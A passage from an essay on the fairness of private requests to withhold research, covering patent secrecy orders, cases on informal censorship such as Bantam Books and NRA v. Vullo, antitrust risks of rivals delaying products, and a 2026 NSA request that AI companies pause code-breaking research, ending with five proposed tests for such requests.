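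There is also usually no way to appeal a private request. An author who can refuse may not need to appeal, but others may be unable to refuse. Xerox agreed to withhold Ralph Merkle's paper, and Merkle, as its employee, could not submit it to a journal himself. Readers who might have used the work to repair a weakness had no say either.

Formal powers do not always give people a better way to appeal. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, although the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 such orders over 40 years. Inventors had filed 29 administrative claims for compensation since 1945, and the Defense Department had settled only three before they went to court. An author who refuses an informal request may therefore be better off than an inventor with a legal right to compensation.

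Secret evidence is a harder problem because authors cannot respond to what they haven't seen. Officials can also change their minds about what is dangerous. In 1950 a Navy lawyer testified that a patent application for a paint that kept ships' hulls clean would deserve a secrecy order. Years later, the Navy developed another paint for the same purpose, advertised it to companies and licensed it to 24 of them. The Navy may have had good reasons for treating the two paints differently, but an inventor in 1950 could not have checked whether secrecy was justified.

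Someone who asks an author not to publish can sometimes show the author the evidence in confidence. Fission researchers could follow one another's calculations, and in 2026 the AI companies had found the weaknesses themselves. If the author cannot see the evidence, an independent expert can examine it. The expert needs to be free to tell the author that the request is unjustified, because otherwise the review adds little.

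### Outsiders and people who already have the technology

Private requests favour people with connections. Friends of Adi Shamir could call the NSA when the Army tried to suppress his work, but the two Brown University graduates who copied GPT-2 could not get an answer from its developers. Official secrecy has had a similar bias. The House committee concluded that secrecy orders weighed most heavily on inventors outside the defence industry, whom the military's patent board called "John Does".

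Foreigners have a further reason to object, because an American official may treat their nationality as a risk whatever they have done. According to Geo News, the NSA's proposed rules include security clearances that could exclude foreign staff from sensitive work. But informal requests can reach foreigners whom a national law cannot. In 1939, fission researchers in New York could cable colleagues in Paris and offer them the same terms as Americans. A fair request would depend on what someone could release, and everyone who could release it would get the same explanation.

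People who already have a technology can also use private requests to keep it to themselves. OpenAI could keep studying the full GPT-2 while asking others not to publish copies. An intelligence agency that has broken a code can exploit it for as long as the break stays unpublished, while everyone else remains vulnerable. Even if the danger is real, the person asking may gain from exaggerating it.

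Defenders of private pressure usually argue that the first group to develop a technology is often the first to understand its dangers, and that giving it to more people might make matters worse. This is a good reason to let that group warn others, but not to let it decide alone how long everyone else must wait. The group can make its request for restraint more credible by accepting the same limit. Several signatories of the 1974 letter on genetic engineering gave up experiments of their own, and scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had abandoned plans to make them. A group that cannot give up its technology can at least let independent researchers examine it.

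### The 1978 opinion and Pierce's argument

When an official asks an author not to publish, the author will want to know whether the government could order the same thing. An order that blocks speech before publication is a prior restraint, and American courts accept very few of them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that there was a "heavy presumption" against such restraints. A state could still require films to be submitted to a censor, but the censor had to go to court promptly and prove that the law allowed a ban, and could delay the film only briefly in the meantime.

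In May 1978 John Harmon of the Justice Department concluded in a memorandum to Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, that the arms-export regulations were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on "cryptographic ideas and information" from private scientists and mathematicians. The opinion was internal and did not bind the courts or other agencies. In 1980 the NSA still held that the regulations authorised such a restraint.

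In 1984, Pierce reached the same conclusion as Harmon. He began by showing how broad the rules were. They required a licence to export even unclassified information that could help someone design or make a listed weapon. A federal court had observed that this requirement could cover the basic principles of a diesel engine, because military trucks were on the list. An American could "export" information by discussing it at a symposium abroad. Anyone who wilfully broke the rules faced up to two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

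Pierce argued that requiring a licence for a scientific paper was a prior restraint, and that the regulations lacked a necessary safeguard because they did not require a court to review the government's decision. When the government cites national security, courts sometimes accept restraints they would otherwise reject, but Pierce thought this exception depended heavily on whether Congress had approved the restraint. The 1954 law behind the regulations mentioned technical data, but its 1976 replacement left out the phrase, and the legislative record contained no explanation. Congress had been much clearer about nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act, which the government relied on in the *Progressive* case.

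The limited review law that Pierce wanted would have one advantage over informal pressure, since an author can challenge a law in court. But the history of secrecy orders shows that a law can operate for decades without such a challenge. A new law would need to require the government to go to court, because few authors can afford to.

The NSA can ask an author to wait. But if an official hints that publishing may be a crime, a cautious author may obey a rule that a court would strike down, and the rule then stays in force because nobody challenges it. Daniel Bernstein had to sue the government over its export rules in the 1990s to publish a cipher.

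The government can also restrict people who have agreed to keep its secrets. Pierce cites *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing, even though the government did not claim that his book contained classified information. Clearances could restrict AI researchers in a similar way if they came with such a promise. A researcher could refuse the clearance, but might then have to give up the work.

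### Persuasion and coercion

The leading case on informal censorship is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission could not ban a book, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and asked them to cooperate. It also told them that it could recommend prosecution and that the police had copies of the lists.

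One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices. It stopped filling orders for the listed books, including the bestseller *Peyton Place*, and collected unsold copies from shops. A police officer usually visited to ask what it had done in response. The state's attorney general later conceded that several of the listed publications were not legally obscene.

Rhode Island argued that it was only giving advice. The court agreed that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but found that his compliance "was not voluntary". The commission had set up a system of prior restraint with no notice, hearing or judicial review.

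According to the Congressional Research Service, the modern distinction between officials who try to "convince" and those who try to "coerce" comes from this case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press gives the example of an official who threatens to refer journalists for prosecution if they publish government secrets.

In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. It alleged that, in a private meeting, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they dropped gun groups. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*, by one of the NRA's lawyers, reproduces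 much of the opinion.

The court held that the NRA could sue if an official's conduct, seen in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat". Vullo's power over the insurers was relevant but not decisive. An offer to overlook violations could be as coercive as a threat to punish them. Officials could still criticise the NRA and urge others to do the same, and voters could judge what they said. But the court called the ballot box "an especially poor check" on threats made in private.

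Although the NRA won on the principle, an appeals court dismissed its claim in July 2025 because Vullo had immunity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*. This defence can protect officials from damages when earlier cases did not make it clear enough that their conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court refused the NRA's request to intervene on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2026).

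People who lose the chance to speak may also struggle to show that the government was responsible. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing (the legal right to bring the case) to seek an order against the officials. The summary in the Court's *Murthy v. Missouri Revisions* (2024) explains that platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgement. Sperry's *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (2024) concluded that "backdoor censorship" had become much harder to challenge.

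The publishers in *Bantam Books* could show that the commission's notices had made the wholesaler withdraw their books. The court noted that a distributor has little reason to sue over a few lost titles, whereas the publisher may lose its investment. Similarly, an AI company may find it easier to give up one line of research than to fight the government, while an employee loses several years' work. An employee who sued would have to show that the company held back the work because of an official's request rather than its own caution, which is harder to prove if the request was secret.

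The parties in *Murthy* later agreed to settle, and in March 2026 they signed a *Consent Decree* that required approval from the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. For ten years, the decree bars three health and cybersecurity agencies from threatening social media companies over lawful posts. It lets the agencies give the companies information that the companies are "free to use as they wish", which is a useful description of a legitimate request. But the decree protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms. It does not cover the NSA or AI research, and it preserves the government's authority to investigate and prosecute threats to national security.

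These cases might help an AI company that officials had threatened over a paper. They offer less certain protection against the NSA's 2026 request, because the agency asked companies to pause research rather than withhold a finished paper. The government could argue that running a code-breaking experiment is conduct, not speech. A company could answer that nobody can publish a result without first doing the research. No court has settled how far that argument would protect AI experiments.

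### Anthropic's supply-chain designation

A government can penalize a refusal without mentioning the request. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any such limits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

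The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

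Anthropic reportedly paused its code-breaking research in the same month that it asked for the rehearing. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the request to pause came from the department that had designated the company a risk. A Commerce Department order had also forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. Its managers would have been aware of all this however politely an NSA official made the request.

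This does not mean that the NSA coerced Anthropic. The company had reported its discoveries to the government itself, and it had shown in its dispute with the Pentagon that it was willing to refuse an official demand. OpenAI and Google reportedly paused similar research, though neither had received the same designation. All three companies also had their own good reasons to be careful with attacks on the encryption that protects their customers.

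But those reasons do not show that Anthropic was free to refuse. An agency with this much power could make that freedom more credible by promising in writing that a refusal would not affect contracts, licences or the review of unreleased models. It could also assign those decisions to other officials and not tell them how the company had answered. The promise would not remove all fear, but it would give a company evidence to use in court if the government later punished it for refusing.

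### When a competitor asks

A competitor usually can't punish a company for refusing a request not to publish, but it may profit if the company agrees. When OpenAI's president publicly warned in August 2026 about Chinese models with strong hacking skills, his company was selling access to closed models. Later tests of GLM-5.3 showed that the warning was reasonable, but Z.ai also had reason to ask whether OpenAI would gain from a delay.

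A competitor can reduce this conflict of interest by giving its evidence to an independent tester, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and letting the tester approach the developer. The competitor can also say what it will do with its own model. A company that asks a rival to withhold a dangerous skill while selling the same skill to its own customers needs to explain why its safeguards justify the difference.

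If rivals agree to hold back products, they may also break antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and judge many others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that hears a warning and decides alone to delay its model has made no agreement. It takes a greater legal risk if it promises to wait as long as its rival does.

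Good intentions do not make such a promise lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Companies can still share evidence about a hazard, and they can often agree on safety standards that leave them free to compete.

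The public has good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to wait for its sake. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation against smog, and they settled without admitting the charge. An agreement between AI companies could likewise delay a safer model along with a dangerous one.

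A government request does not automatically protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their efforts to support prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. If the NSA asked three companies separately and each decided for itself, they would probably not have an agreement with each other. It would be less clear whether they had one if each agreed to the request only after hearing that the other two would stop.

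American law offers a safer way to cooperate. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and must publish that finding. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. None of the published accounts of the 2026 pause mentions such an agreement.

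Antitrust law discourages the most effective kind of private request between rivals, in which each company promises to wait to publish if the other does. A public warning is legally safer, but the other company may find it harder to agree without seeming to give in. An independent tester can help by giving both companies the same evidence and letting each decide separately.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests of a private request:

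1. **Reasons given.** The author, or an independent expert whom the author trusts, can examine the evidence.
2. **Refusal without penalty.** The author can publish without losing a grant, contract, licence or job because of it.
3. **Independent appeal.** Someone outside the asking organisation can hear an objection and recommend that the request end.
4. **A time limit.** The request ends on a stated date unless the person asking makes a new case.
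5. **Later disclosure.** The public eventually learns who asked, what they wanted and what happened.

The second test is essential, because a request that carries a penalty is an order. The other tests should be stricter when the person asking has more power or more to gain. A colleague who writes to a friend about a dangerous experiment does not need an appeal panel, but should still give a reason. A spy agency that asks three leading AI companies to stop the same research should meet all five tests.

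A time limit matters because secrecy tends to outlast its purpose. The House committee describes radar-absorbing tiles that the Air Force declassified in September 1970. The secrecy order on a patent application for them remained in force until February 1975. Even when officials act in good faith, they may have no reason to reopen an old file unless it has a deadline.

The person asking may object that these conditions are too slow for an emergency or reveal too much. An author could agree to wait two weeks while an expert reviews the evidence, so that the research stays unpublished during an appeal. Disclosure can wait until the weakness is fixed, and it can omit technical details. If even the existence of the request must stay secret, a court or legislative committee could check every few months whether the secrecy is still needed.

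| Test | NSA procedure, 1981 | GPT-2 requests, 2019 | NSA request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Only as far as the NSA thought feasible | Yes, in Leahy's case | The companies had the evidence; the public did not |
| Refusal without penalty | Yes on paper, but the NSA reportedly threatened legal enforcement later | Yes | Unclear |
| Independent appeal | An advisory panel, with three of five members chosen outside the NSA | None | None reported |
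| Time limit | None for delays the NSA requested | None stated | None announced |
| Later disclosure | Public rules, but few details of cases | Leahy told his story; OpenAI gave few details about other groups | Journalists revealed it |

The 1981 procedure did well for a scheme run by an intelligence agency. Its main weakness was that an author might never learn why the NSA objected, though the appeal panel partly made up for this. The agency's reported threats to enforce restrictive laws were a more serious problem, because they would have made every later invitation look less voluntary.

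OpenAI had little power over other developers in 2019, and it still thanked the Brown graduates for comments on its report after they had published their copy of GPT-2. A way to appeal would have added little, because developers could discuss whether to publish with anyone and then decide for themselves. A clear end date would have helped, because OpenAI was asking people to wait for a policy it was still working out.

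The NSA's request is harder to defend. A short emergency pause was reasonable because the companies themselves had found weaknesses in codes that protect much of the internet. But Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October, and by early December nobody had announced an end date or an independent review. The NSA did not respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

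The NSA could correct much of this without revealing the weaknesses. It could confirm that it had made a request, promise not to penalise a refusal and set a date for the pause to end. Before that date, outside cryptographers with access to the evidence could advise on whether to extend the pause. Some of these advisers should not depend on the NSA or the AI companies for their work, and researchers who want to resume should be able to present their case to the group.
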